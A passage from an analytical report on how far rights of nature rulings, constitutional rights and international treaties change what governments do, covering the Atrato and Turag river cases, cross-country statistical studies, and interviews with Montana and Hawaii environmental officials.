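The same audit covers another 2016 ruling on mining. To carry it out, the government set up a working group of several agencies to investigate the effects of mining, and in December 2020 a high court declared the relevant order fulfilled. Setting up a working group is easier to finish than cleaning a river basin, which requires dozens of agencies to keep working and spending for decades.

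*Avances de las Órdenes Judiciales por la Corporación Autónoma Regional del Chocó* (Moreno Mena, Rojas Lemus and Hinestroza Cuesta, 2026) examines documents from one of those agencies, the environmental agency for Chocó, the region through which most of the river flows. The agency reported that it had built 87 percent of Order 5 into its plan for 2020 to 2023. Between 2016 and 2025, it carried out 17 percent of the required clean-up activities. The percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, but they are a clear example of the decoupling of policy from practice.

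Much of the agency's work was correspondence. It wrote to the police commander about illegal mining, wrote again when that had no effect, asked the governor to act, and asked municipalities to include the clean-up plan in their own plans. It also took part in operations against illegal mines and ran projects to restore 170 hectares. The agency blamed its small budget and the need to agree every action with the communities and other government bodies, some of which were in charge of the relevant orders.

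### Guardians without a budget

The court planned for one guardian from the state and one from the communities, but community organisations objected that no single person could represent such a varied basin. The environment ministry now represents the state, while seven Afro-descendant and Indigenous organisations supply 14 community guardians between them. The guardians take part in decisions about the ruling and carry information back to their communities.

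But they control no money, and they depend on logistical help from the state even to attend meetings. The role can also be dangerous. Security forces have raided illegal mines, destroyed the machinery and left. Richardson and Bustos describe how armed groups linked to the mines then retaliated against local people. Officials could count such a raid as progress on Order 6 even though it left the residents who had asked for the court's protection less safe.

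More than 30 state institutions have duties under the ruling, and the court did not clearly put any of them in charge. Guardians told Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues that several institutions took up to two years to receive formal notice and start working out what the ruling meant for them. Many local governments still see the ruling mainly as a drain on their budgets.

### What happened to the land and water

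One of the five people interviewed in Colombia estimated that mining had affected about 50,000 more hectares of the basin since the ruling. The study does not explain how the interviewee arrived at this figure.

Restoration has covered much less land. Interviewees described one project that spent about $2.2 million on some 300 hectares and another that is spending about $5.2 million on close to 7,000. That is roughly $7,300 per hectare in the first and $740 in the second, so "restoration" presumably means something quite different in each. At these rates, restoring just the land damaged since the ruling would cost between about $37 million and $370 million, if the estimate of 50,000 hectares is right.

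*From Maps to Mandates*, by Ríos-Orjuela and colleagues, used satellite images to track ten types of vegetation cover from 2006 to 2023 on land governed by Afro-Colombian community councils and in Indigenous reserves. Natural cover kept shrinking, especially on the councils' land, where mining and infrastructure expanded. The reserves changed less. The paper links the differences to armed conflict, mining concessions granted without consultation, and how the communities govern their land.

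This is good evidence that the ruling did not stop the damage, but weaker evidence about whether it slowed the damage, because both kinds of land were under the same ruling. Satellite images also can't show mercury in the water. Meira's *The Atrato River Was Given Rights*, published by the advocacy group Earth Law Center, cites recent studies that still found mercury building up in fish and contaminating sediment at levels that pose a moderate to high ecological risk.

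The failure of Order 6 also complicates the lesson of Los Cedros, because ending illegal mining is a prohibition too, and seems at first as clear as the ban in Ecuador. A ban is self-enforcing only when it applies to people who need the state's permission. Cancelling a permit stops a company that needs one to operate, but not a miner who never had one and who may have the protection of an armed group. In 2011, 99.2 percent of the 527 registered mining operations in Chocó had no mining title.

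### The Turag and the rivers of Bangladesh

In 2019, Bangladesh's High Court issued 17 directives to protect the Turag, a heavily polluted river that flows through Dhaka, and the country's other rivers. Some were severe. The court ordered officials to treat river grabbing, the illegal occupation of rivers and their banks, as a crime, to publish the names of the people responsible, and to bar them from bank loans and from running for office.

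The court made an existing government body, the National River Conservation Commission, the guardian of all these rivers. In 2022 the commission had 48 officers and an annual budget of about $400,000. Bangladesh has about 1,400 rivers, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute study, so each officer would be responsible for about 29 rivers, and the budget would provide less than $300 a year for each river. The commission cannot punish anyone; when it learns of a violation, it sends a letter advising the relevant ministry to act.

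The court could not fix this by giving the commission more to do. One directive told it to remove illegal structures from the Turag within 30 days. The order was specific, but Bangladeshi law gave the power to evict people mainly to the district administration. Another directive required other agencies to get the commission's approval for projects on rivers, which conflicted with the environment department's authority over pollution. The commission proposed a law in 2020 to increase its powers, but the draft failed, and there had been no further progress by May 2026.

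Compiling and publishing the list of offenders should have been easier, since it requires no power to evict anyone. By the end of 2022 the commission had identified 37,000 river encroachers in a survey that cost about $2.8 million, seven times the commission's annual budget. It then decided not to publish the names. Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues treat this decision as a sign that the commission is vulnerable to political and industrial influence. A guardian that sits under the Ministry of Shipping and depends on the government for its staff and money has little protection from such pressure.

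There was some enforcement, but not necessarily against the worst offenders. Alison Dyke, a co-author of the study, told Inside Climate News (*Rights of Nature Laws Are Coming Up Against Legal Systems*) that officials had treated people in informal riverside settlements as encroachers and polluters and evicted them. Poor families are much easier to remove than factories, and an inspector who only counted evictions would record these as compliance.

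The evidence on Bangladesh is thinner than that on Los Cedros. It comes from six interviews, published research and official documents, and nobody has scored the 17 directives individually. A later court decision also made the directives non-binding, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to weak institutions and how much to agencies no longer having to obey.

### A negotiated statute and a persistent court

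New Zealand's Parliament gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017 by passing into law an agreement that the Whanganui Māori and the government had negotiated for years to settle historical grievances. The river has two guardians, one representing the Māori side and one representing the Crown, and the settlement included a NZ$30 million fund for the river. The government had agreed to its duties and their cost before they took effect. In Colombia and Bangladesh, by contrast, courts imposed duties on agencies that had opposed the case or had no part in it.

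Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues contrast the New Zealand statute's detailed procedures and institutions with the vagueness of the Turag ruling. They compare legal design using existing literature, which does not establish that the Whanganui is now healthier. The statute also required less of existing users. It left current water permits in place, including those of a hydroelectric scheme that diverts water from the river's headwaters, whereas the Los Cedros ruling struck out the permits that mattered most. The Whanganui settlement may have lasted partly because it took little from anyone powerful.

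The Whanganui settlement may be a different kind of case from Colombia's. Bustos, in *Rethinking Nature's Rights*, cites an argument by Cribb and colleagues that the settlement is mainly about the rights of Indigenous people. On that view, the river has good guardians because an organised people with a long-standing claim insisted on it, and the agreement took the form of legal personhood. Colombia's court drew on the New Zealand model but could not reproduce the negotiations behind it.

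Argentina's Supreme Court tried to make up for a lack of political agreement by staying involved. In 2008 it ordered the national, provincial and city governments to clean up the Matanza-Riachuelo, a badly polluted river in Buenos Aires. The ruling rested on people's right to a healthy environment and gave the river no rights. The court held a single basin authority responsible and made its president personally liable to daily fines for delay. It assigned a lower-court judge to enforce the ruling, asked the national ombudsman and several NGOs to monitor compliance, and continued to hold public hearings.

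This arrangement had most of what the Atrato ruling lacked, including a lead agency and a penalty. It helped produce visible work, such as clearing the riverbanks and building a large sewer system, but more than a decade later many families were still waiting to be moved from contaminated land. In 2012 the Supreme Court took the case away from the enforcing judge after reports that clean-up contracts had gone to companies linked to him. In 2024 it ended its supervision, although the river was still polluted. The Riachuelo case suggests that a court can get much more done if it keeps supervising its orders after issuing them, but that the supervision may have to last more than a decade.

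### Precedent and mobilisation

Defenders of these rulings think that checking them order by order misses much of their value. Meira calls litigation an "indispensable beginning" and argues that the Atrato case started a transformation that courts could not complete alone. A ruling can influence other judges and give people a text to organise around.

The rulings have influenced other courts. After the rulings on the Atrato and the Colombian Amazon, Colombian judges recognised at least 15 more ecosystems as holders of rights. Ecuador's Constitutional Court relied on Los Cedros in a later case, and the Ombudsman's Office often cites it. In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights became the first international tribunal to recognise the rights of nature. But most of this influence consists of courts adopting the principle, which they can keep doing even if governments do not carry it out.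 In Ecuador, major rulings also became less frequent after 2022, and the NYU MOTH Project found that lower courts applied Los Cedros unevenly.

Copying the model elsewhere may also reproduce its faults. Bustos argues that courts often recognise nature's rights without giving clear guidance on how to implement them, so governments are unsure what they owe and to whom. In some cases, courts have also left Indigenous communities out of the process, despite using Indigenous ideas to justify the ruling.

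The case for mobilisation is stronger, at least on the Atrato. Community organisations used the ruling to redesign the guardianship and to bring officials to the basin for meetings. They also got some agencies to plan around local farming seasons and customs. According to one guardian, one of the ruling's greatest achievements is that institutions no longer make decisions "from a desk in Bogotá". Residents had long wanted these changes in who has a say, and a table of orders and scores would mostly leave them out.

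These communities were well organised before the ruling, so not all the credit belongs to it. Four grassroots organisations brought the case after years of campaigning. The ruling gave them a formal role and something to hold officials to, but not the means to stop the mining.

In Bangladesh, an NGO brought the case, and the court gave riverside communities no part in the guardianship. Those communities have since filed a growing number of lawsuits to defend their rivers. The ruling may have encouraged them, or they may have concluded that the official guardian would not protect the rivers.

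## Cross-country statistics on constitutional rights and treaties

Researchers compare many countries to estimate how often a right on paper changes what a government does, because a handful of well-known rulings isn't enough to tell. They record which rights each constitution contains in each year, find a score for how well the government respects those rights in practice, and check whether the two are correlated. Mila Versteeg, a law professor, began one of the main datasets as a doctoral student. She coded every national constitution in force in 1946 and every later change, noting when each of more than a hundred provisions appeared or disappeared.

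### The selection problem

Countries choose their own constitutions, so those with a right may differ from those without it in ways that also affect how they behave. Researchers call this the selection problem. A government that already tolerates unions loses little by writing the right to unionise into its constitution, and the right will then look effective even if it did nothing. A government that persecutes unions may add the same right for show, which will make it look useless or even harmful.

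In *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights*, Chilton and Versteeg describe four increasingly demanding comparisons they made for a 2020 book. To see how much the choice of comparison matters, suppose researchers score respect for union rights from 0 to 100.

| | Five years before | Five years after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries that add the right | 50 | 53 | +3 |
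| Countries that do not | 48 | 42 | −6 |

Comparing the two groups after adoption gives an estimated effect of 11 points, but this includes the adopters' initial 2-point lead. Comparing the adopters before and after gives only 3 points, but this leaves out the 6-point decline in union rights elsewhere. If the adopters would otherwise have declined by the same amount, the right's effect was 9 points. The real data on unions follow roughly this pattern, with respect for workers' rights declining in the comparison countries and rising in countries that added the right.

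The fourth comparison is a regression that also adjusts for other factors that might influence both the constitution and the government's conduct, but only those that researchers can measure. If a revolution topples a dictator, and the new government writes a constitution and frees the union leaders in the same year, their release may look like an effect of the constitution in all four comparisons, even though the revolution caused it.

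### Unions, parties and churches

Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, tested six political rights in 186 countries. Countries respected organisational rights better where their constitutions contained them, but individual rights showed no such pattern. In a working-paper version, they tried to account for selection by estimating what each country wanted. They used the rights that countries had adopted since 1946 to estimate how likely each country was to protect a particular right in its constitution, then matched countries on that likelihood. Again, only organisational rights were associated with better practice.

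*How Constitutional Rights Matter* covers eight rights. Countries that added the right to unionise, the right to form political parties or freedom of religion to their constitutions tended to respect that right better afterwards. Little changed after countries added free speech, freedom of movement, a ban on torture, or rights to education and healthcare.

*Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, a post on the blog Summary, Judgment, explains the difference. A government has a near-monopoly on force, so it respects a right it dislikes only when a violation would hurt it politically. To do that harm, citizens must agree that the government has violated a right, and then enough of them must act together that nobody is left protesting alone. A union can tell its members that a new law violates their rights and assure each of them that the others will turn up to protest. It also has a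 strong motive to do so, because it would not survive the abolition of the right to unionise.

Free speech has defenders too, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, but people can speak freely without joining anything, so its defenders have to find supporters who care about the right for its own sake. Chilton and Versteeg think the mechanism can work even in autocracies without independent courts, because many modern autocrats draw powers from the constitution and want to appear to obey it. They don't expect it to stop a determined government, and compare constitutional rights to speed bumps.

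The line between organisational and individual rights is less clear than the theory needs. In *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, a review of the book, Linos asks why free speech doesn't count as organisational when media companies defend it, or healthcare when hospitals do. The book's answer is that unions, churches and parties provide concrete benefits mainly to their own members, which keeps the members loyal. This is plausible, but the statistics cover only three organisational rights and five individual ones, so reclassifying even one could change the results. The two groups also differ in other ways. Some individual rights require expensive schools and hospitals, and torture usually happens in secret.

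A strong labour movement might win both a constitutional clause and better treatment, so the clause could reflect the unions' strength without adding to it. Chilton and Versteeg use case studies to argue that organised groups do use the constitutional text, but they acknowledge that their regressions cannot establish causation.

If the theory is right, a constitutional environmental right starts at a disadvantage because it has no established organisation, such as a union or church, to defend it. The organised communities along the Atrato River in Colombia come closer to filling that role.

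### When a constitution promises too much

Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* that long lists of constitutional rights weaken the protection of rights in general. A government that cannot afford to fulfil every right must choose among them, and can neglect the ones it dislikes. Rights also conflict, so a government can violate one in the name of another. Citizens then find it harder to agree that the government has violated the constitution, because it can cite the same constitution in its defence.

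To find out whether the public sees such a trade-off, Chilton and Versteeg surveyed 4,046 Chileans in August 2022, shortly before a referendum on a draft constitution with one of the world's longest lists of rights. They presented half of the respondents with arguments for and against more rights, and 76.8 percent of that half thought more rights were better. In an experiment, they also asked people to imagine that a country with a right to healthcare or gender equality was about to add 5, 10, 15 or 20 other rights, and to rate the effect on the existing right on a scale where 3 meant no change. The average answers were 3.14 for healthcare and 3.60 for gender equality, and the number of new rights made little difference. Although most of those asked favored more rights, most respondents did not intend to vote for the draft, and voters rejected it.

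The survey is evidence about beliefs. To study practice, Chilton and Versteeg counted how many of 102 possible rights each constitution contained, using data on up to 198 countries from 1946 to 2018. The median count rose from 24 to 44. They compared these counts with the Human Rights Score, which combines several sources on how governments treat people. One point on the score equals one standard deviation. After adjusting for income, population, democracy and the year, they found that each additional right was associated with a score about 0.011 lower. That difference is tiny for one right, but the score falls from 0.39 for constitutions at the 10th percentile of rights counts to −0.14 for those at the 90th.

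This comparison has the selection problem, since people who have suffered under bad governments may demand longer lists of rights. So Chilton and Versteeg also followed 96 new constitutions from five years before adoption to ten years after. Ecuador's 2008 constitution had the most rights, with 84. They compared the 23 constitutions with at least 55 rights to the other 73. After adoption, the countries with the long lists did worse by 0.301, or about a third of a standard deviation.

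The two groups had followed similar paths in the five years before adoption, which counts against the idea that the countries with long lists were already deteriorating. Chilton and Versteeg admit that the cut-off of 55 rights was arbitrary, so they tried 41 different cut-offs. The difference was negative every time, but became statistically significant only when the "long" group was limited to roughly the top third. The result also held when they included only constitutions adopted after 1980 or after 1990. These checks reuse most of the same countries, so they are much weaker evidence than 41 separate studies would be.

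Countries that followed similar paths before adopting new constitutions could still have diverged afterward for other reasons. A country that writes 60 rights into its constitution after a regime collapses may face a more turbulent decade than one that writes 30 during a quiet reform, whatever the text contains. The study also excluded constitutions replaced within the sixteen years and most of those written at independence. The Human Rights Score mainly reflects physical abuses such as torture, political killings and imprisonment, so a long list of rights could improve housing or water without raising the score.

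Chilton and Versteeg believe that long lists of rights cause some of the harm, but say they cannot definitively establish this. They know of no large-scale case in which something outside a country's control determined how many rights it adopted, and they cannot fully rule out that other forces drive both the long lists and the poor records. They also say the effect may depend on a country's political system or on how it adopted its constitution, and that the relationship will not hold everywhere.

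Their case study of Russia shows how the mechanism could work. The 1993 constitution put Russia in the top quarter of countries for the number of constitutional rights. Russia's average Human Rights Score fell from about −1.2 in the five years before adoption to −1.8 in the ten years after. Officials and their allies learned to use some rights against others. Lawmakers defended a 2017 law that weakened penalties for domestic violence by citing the constitution's protection of the family. In 2018 parliament ended compulsory teaching of minority languages in the name of students' freedom to choose what they study, and schools typically moved the lessons to two optional hours a week.

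The government may not have needed the long list. In 2001 Gazprom Media, a state-controlled company, took over NTV, the main independent television station, by calling in loans to its parent company. Officials described the takeover as a business dispute. If the government could silence its leading critic this way, it could probably have found other excuses for the rest.

### The favourable evidence on environmental rights

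Some of the most optimistic findings come from a 2012 study by the environmental lawyer David Boyd, which *Do Constitutions Matter?* (Jeffords and Minkler, 2014) summarises. Boyd examined 92 countries with a constitutional right to live in a healthy environment and found that 78 had built the right into major legislation. The right had a smaller but growing effect on lawsuits. Boyd also found that procedural rights (to information, participation and access to the courts) were important complements. *Toward Environmental Democracy?* (Gellers and Jeffords, 2018) likewise found that countries with procedural environmental rights did better on environmental justice, especially access to information.

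Passing a law is a step towards compliance but may still leave a country far from the intended outcome. Countries without a constitutional environmental right also pass environmental laws. The United Kingdom has no single written constitution and Iceland's contains no environmental right, but in 2012 they ranked 9th and 13th of 132 countries on Yale's Environmental Performance Index.

Boyd also compared ecological footprints, which measure how much of nature's regenerative capacity people use. The average footprint was smaller in 116 countries with constitutional environmental provisions than in 34 without. But richer people consume more, and several rich countries have no such provisions, so the difference may largely reflect wealth.

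Jeffords and Minkler tried to get closer to cause and effect by using instrumental variables. This method requires something that makes countries more likely to adopt a right but affects the environment only through that adoption. A lottery would be ideal. Suppose one sends 50 of 100 countries to a workshop on drafting environmental rights. Thirty of those 50 adopt the right, compared with 10 of the others, and the workshop countries later average 2 points higher on an environmental index. The workshop raised adoption by 40 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the right is 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 points, among the countries that adopted it because of the workshop.

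Jeffords and Minkler had no lottery, so they used three substitutes:

- how many other constitutions already contained an environmental right when a country wrote its own
- how many of eight other economic and social rights the constitution contained, such as primary education and a ban on child labour
- the age of the constitution or of the environmental provision, whichever was lower

All three should help predict adoption, because drafters copy from one another and newer constitutions tend to contain more rights. The outcomes were the Yale index and its two parts, which cover ecosystems and environmental health. Jeffords and Minkler used only rights in force by 1999 and outcomes from 2000 onwards, so that the right came before the outcome. This left 71 to 84 countries, depending on the calculation.

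They concluded that constitutions matter for the environment. The ordinary regressions, which didn't use the three substitutes, gave much weaker results. The environmental right was statistically significant in only a few of them, and never for environmental health, a measure that gives heavy weight to child mortality and access to clean water.

The improvement is surprising because, if greener countries were more likely to adopt the right, the ordinary regressions should have overstated its benefits, and correcting for this should have weakened the result. Perhaps countries with worse environmental problems are more likely to adopt the right, which would hide its benefits. Or the substitutes may affect the environment in some way other than through the right.

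A constitution's age could also be related to pollution through the collapse of communism, when many countries wrote new constitutions and pollution fell because factories closed. Adjusting for income and continent, as Jeffords and Minkler did, removes only part of this effect. The count of other social rights could bias the estimate in either direction. If Chilton and Versteeg are right about rights inflation, those rights affect how a government treats all the others, which would make the environmental right look less beneficial than it is. But governments that promise schooling and unemployment benefits may also care more about clean rivers, which would make the right look more beneficial than it is.

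The result may also depend on the edition of the index. Jeffords and Minkler write that their findings "do substantially change" with the 2014 edition, although this could be a typo for "do not substantially change".

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Jeffords and Minkler's index includes forests, fish stocks and carbon emissions, while the Human Rights Score mostly measures state violence. A government could protect the environment better while torturing more prisoners. In the 2025 data, the group of newer rights that includes environmental ones had the strongest negative correlation with the Human Rights Score. Chilton and Versteeg warn against reading much into this, because countries with many rights of one type tend to have many of the other types.

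The comparisons in the 2020 book stop five years after a country adopts a right. That may be long enough for a government to stop arresting union organisers, but an environmental right usually works through new laws, agencies and budgets, which can take longer. Colombia's government took three years just to adopt a plan for the Atrato. A longer window would capture slow effects but make it harder to attribute them to the right, which is why Chilton and Versteeg kept theirs short.

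A right that works through agencies also depends on how well those agencies function. Boyd found that weak legal institutions held environmental rights back in Africa and in parts of Asia and Eastern Europe. Chen (2010), one of several studies that Jeffords and Minkler review, compared 71 countries and found stricter environmental policy where the rule of law was stronger. Jeffords and Minkler adjusted for the rule of law in their own analysis, and got similar results when they used a measure of government effectiveness instead.

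But adjusting for capacity is different from asking whether a right works better where capacity is high. That question needs an extra term:

outcome = a + b × right + c × capacity + d × (right × capacity)

Without the last term, the equation gives the right the same effect, b, in Norway as in Chad. If the right helps only where officials can carry it out, b will be an average of large benefits in some countries and none in others. A study with more capable governments in its sample will report a larger effect, even if the effect depends on government capability in the same way everywhere.

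### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Governments negotiate treaties with one another, so the evidence on treaties is more relevant to promises between rivals. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, which Hoffman and colleagues published in PNAS in 2022, is the broadest review of this evidence. Hoffman, who led the work, describes it in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Only about 82 had enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically.

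Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

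In treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design feature negotiators could change that was associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. Transparency makes violations more likely to be detected, but that hardly matters if violators face no consequences.

Trade treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms, as Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Nine of the 20 in the study had them, according to ABC 17 News. This is likely because a country can raise its own tariffs if its partner does, and exporters on both sides will lobby to keep the agreement. They have the same motive and means to defend a trade treaty that a union has to defend the right to strike. Nobody can retaliate in the same way when a foreign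 government jails its own journalists.

Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties on other subjects are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. This goes further than the evidence, because governments choose which treaties have enforcement provisions. They may accept sanctions mainly where they already expect to comply. If so, those treaties would look more effective even if nobody imposed a sanction.

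These results are a better guide to whether researchers have detected an effect than to how big it is. To combine studies of very different outcomes, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A small effect in a huge sample can therefore produce the same Z-statistic as a large effect in a small one. Some of the treaties may also have had effects that nobody has studied well yet.

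Smaller groups of countries negotiated agreements with better results, particularly groups of fewer than about five. Poirier suggests small groups may be more like-minded and feel more accountable, while Poirier and Hoffman think consensus among many countries may dilute a text. Summit declarations on AI, with dozens of signatories and no penalties, have the features associated with the weakest results.

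Studies found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force. Hoffman takes this to mean that treaties work mainly by socialising governments during negotiations, and that the legal obligations matter less. But selection could produce the same pattern. A government that has just decided to ban a chemical may sign a treaty against it in the same year, so most of the change has already happened by the time the treaty enters into force.

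Findings on human rights treaties seem to depend on the method used. According to *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties*, large statistical studies have broadly found little or no effect, and sometimes backsliding, while case studies tend to be more positive. Case studies often follow activists who are using a treaty, whereas global averages also include countries where nobody is using it. If Simmons is right that treaties matter most in countries that are partly democratic or in transition, a treaty could make a real difference in twenty countries and still have almost no effect on the average.

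## Interviews with officials who apply environmental rights

In *Why Constitutional Environmental Rights Don't Matter*, Ziaja (2026) interviewed water and fisheries managers in Montana and Hawaii to find out whether officials who decide on permits ever think about the constitution, which national averages can't show. Both states adopted a constitutional right to a "clean and healthful environment" in the 1970s.

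### Eleven interviews

Ziaja, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, held 11 interviews of one to two hours each between May and September 2022. Other law professors supplied the first contacts, and Ziaja asked each interviewee to suggest more. The interviewees included board members, scientists, agency lawyers and current and former deputy directors. Ziaja sorted the transcripts by theme and compared them with agency documents and court cases.

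Interviewees brought up statutes and other parts of the constitution, but none mentioned the environmental right until Ziaja asked about it directly. Some did not know the right existed. A Hawaii interviewee recalled that a law professor had emailed one manager about the right, and the manager wrote back to ask whether it was in the state constitution.

In Montana, a supervisor said the environmental right's provisions "don't cross anyone's mind" when the agency decides on permits. A lawyer who had advised agency staff said none of them had ever asked whether a decision might infringe the right. Another lawyer thought staff found the wording too "amorphous and vague" to act on.

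Eleven interviews is a small sample, and the study's notes cite only three people from Montana. But the interviewees were people environmental law professors knew, or people those contacts recommended, and they were probably more aware of environmental law than their colleagues. If so, officials in general may be even less familiar with the right than the interviewees were.

The missing states could bias the results the other way. Ziaja also approached agencies in New York and Pennsylvania, but both declined. New York cited pending litigation over its recently adopted environmental right. Pennsylvania's highest court had given the state's own right real force in rulings in 2013 and 2017, so officials in these two states may have had more reason than most to think about the right.

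### Checklists, budgets and the governor's office

Montana's Water Use Act lists what officials must consider when someone applies for a water right. One of the lawyers described the staff's attitude to the list as "this is all we're gonna look at", and said the legislature had never told staff to check applications against the constitution. An official who turns down an application can point to a criterion on the list, but would have to invent and defend a test to rely on the constitution's word "healthful". This makes the statute easier to apply, even though advocates of environmental rights expect officials to give a constitution more weight because it ranks higher. The Los Cedros audit found a similar pattern, with the environment ministry doing worst on its broadest duties.

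Money and staff also mattered more than the constitution. Supervisors generally thought they needed 30 to 50 percent more people. Hawaii's water commission had about 20 staff, all based on one island, and less than $3 million a year to regulate fresh water throughout the state. In Montana, a supervisor said pay was about 85 percent of the market rate and the legislature had told agencies to cut their operating budgets by 5 percent in three or four consecutive sessions. These agencies are much richer than the river guardians of Colombia and Bangladesh, but they too struggled with basic work. One monitoring team in Hawaii was a couple of years behind in entering its data.

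Staff also worried about politicians. In Montana, water users who disliked a decision would threaten to call the governor's office. In Hawaii, managers tried to limit the number of boats crowding a protected reef at Molokini. Tour operators lobbied the legislature, which passed a bill restricting what the managers could do there. The governor vetoed the bill after meeting one of the managers, but the agency still ended up with a voluntary programme instead of the rules it had planned.

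Some officials in Hawaii thought the constitution was the wrong tool for protecting the environment. One said bureaucrats should protect it whether or not a constitution tells them to. Another complained that people who argue from constitutional rights no longer feel they have to convince anyone that their proposal is a good idea.

The right did have one modest use. A Montana agency lawyer sometimes cited it to persuade colleagues to take the Montana Environmental Policy Act (MEPA) seriously. MEPA requires state agencies to study a project's environmental effects before deciding on it.

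### The public trust in Hawaii

Under the public trust doctrine, the state holds resources such as water in trust and must manage them for the public's benefit. Hawaii's constitution contains both this doctrine and the environmental right, and officials there talked about the doctrine regularly. A water manager said it was "ingrained" in how staff think. The same agencies, with the same budgets, hardly knew the environmental right, so underfunding can't explain the difference.

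One likely reason is that the doctrine is part of routine work. Before issuing a water permit, staff go through a checklist that includes the traditional and customary rights of Native Hawaiians, which the doctrine protects. A state law also requires board and commission members to attend training on these rights. Attendance is mixed, but ordinary staff can go during working hours. One manager said the course had made boards better informed.

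Officials also spoke of the doctrine with reverence, tracing it to the laws of the Hawaiian Kingdom and to Kāne, the god of fresh water. Organised environmental groups such as Earthjustice and the Sierra Club defend it in court when they think the state is neglecting the trust. Native Hawaiian rights have even more determined supporters. Protesters have kept a new telescope off Mauna Kea by blocking the road, although the state's supreme court upheld its permit. These examples fit Chilton and Versteeg's theory that rights last better when a group can defend them.

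All of these conditions occur together in one state, so the interviews can't show which matters most. Ziaja suggests other states could copy the training, but doubts they could reproduce the link to native culture. Knowing about a doctrine also doesn't ensure compliance with it. A lawyer in Hawaii said the public trust and the environmental right both looked wonderful on paper, but there was very little enforcement because people "wanted their deals".

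### Held v. Montana and the legislature's answer

Montana's courts also long neglected the state's environmental right. It dates from the 1972 constitution, but the state supreme court gave it force only in 1999, when it ruled that any law infringing the right must pass strict scrutiny. This test requires the state to show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose.

In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people challenged changes to MEPA that stopped agencies from considering greenhouse gases in their reviews. They won at trial in 2023, and in December 2024 the state supreme court held that the right includes a stable climate system and struck down the limits on climate review. But *Two Pivotal Montana Supreme Court Decisions Impact Industry*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, points out that the court rejected much of the wider relief the plaintiffs wanted.

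The state's Department of Environmental Quality began assessing greenhouse gases after the case, at first without a formal procedure, according to KTVH's *Montana DEQ taking public comment on proposed guidance for greenhouse gas assessments*. Then, in 2025, the legislature passed a set of new laws. Drew (2026), in *Court won't move climate lawsuit to eastern Montana*, describes the three that matter most here:

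- Senate Bill 221 and House Bill 285 narrow the scope of environmental reviews and emphasise that agencies cannot use MEPA to withhold a permit, deny it or attach conditions to it.
- House Bill 291 prohibits the state from setting stricter air pollution standards than the federal government.

Senate Bill 221 also required the department to write guidance on assessing greenhouse gases, and the department published the final version in January 2026. *DEQ Releases Final Greenhouse Gas Guidance Document* (McGeffers, 2026) describes the assessments as informational and adds that agencies cannot use them to regulate or deny permits. Montana Public Radio (2025) reported that the state will inventory its emissions but won't regulate them. Officials can therefore comply fully with *Held* without preventing any emissions, which clearly decouples means from ends.

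The legislature had some legal basis for this. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *SB 221* (2025) quotes the supreme court's statement, in a later case, that it had not required the department to regulate greenhouse gases in air permits. The preamble to the legislature's *HB 285* (2025) lists other constitutional rights, including property rights, and asserts that none has priority over another. Chilton and Versteeg warn of governments using one right to limit another in this way.

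The later case concerned a 175-megawatt gas plant near Laurel, on the Yellowstone River. In 2021 the department issued the plant's air permit without evaluating greenhouse gases, arguing that the state did not regulate them (Montana Supreme Court, *MEIC v. DEQ*). Litigation led to a more thorough supplemental assessment in August 2025, but the plant had been operating since 2024. Environmental groups challenged that assessment too, then dropped their lawsuit at the end of November 2026, after five years of litigation. They said they had met some of their goals, according to *Groups agree to dismiss climate lawsuit at natural gas plant* (Desroches, 2026). *Environmental groups drop lawsuit over Laurel gas plant* (Tollefson, 2026) reports that they still thought the state had done too little to measure and document the pollution risks.

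Two further lawsuits test how far the right extends. In December 2025 some of the *Held* plaintiffs asked the supreme court to hear a challenge to the three laws directly. Bloomberg Law's *Montana Top Court Declines Youth Climate Challenges to State Law* (2025) reports that the court declined because they had not shown why the case was too urgent for a trial court. They then went to a trial court, where the speaker of the state House tried to move the case to a town more than seven hours' drive away, under another 2025 law that lets a bill's sponsor move a lawsuit against the bill to the sponsor's own district. The judge refused in June 2026.

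The other lawsuit is against the state's utility regulator, which in September 2026 rejected a petition to consider climate change in its decisions. *Montana PSC sued over climate change* (Juhlin, 2026) reports that seventeen groups, including the state's chapter of the American Academy of Pediatrics, sued the next month.

The constitutional right has lasted. Legislators rewrote MEPA within months of the ruling, but they can't change the constitution without the voters' support. Attempts to amend it failed even in 2023, when Republicans held a supermajority in the legislature.

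### What Hawaii agreed to in the Navahine case

Hawaii's environmental right dates from 1978, but it made little difference in court until 2010, when the state's supreme court ruled that people could sue under it directly. A former agency lawyer told Ziaja that the decision was a shock, and that lawyers then started using the right. In *Navahine v. Hawaiʻi Department of Transportation*, 13 young people relied on it to sue over the state's transport emissions. The parties settled in June 2024, days before the trial.

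The department agreed to reach zero emissions from ground transport, and from sea and air travel between the islands, by 2045. The Environmental Law Institute's *Landmark Climate Settlement Highlights Relevance of Climate Science for Judges* adds that it must take "any actions necessary" to get there. The main steps so far are these:

| Commitment | Progress |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a plan within a year, with emissions targets every five years | The department released a plan in mid-2025 and a final version that October |
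| Report progress every year and invite public comment | The department treats the plan as a "living document" and intends to adjust it annually |
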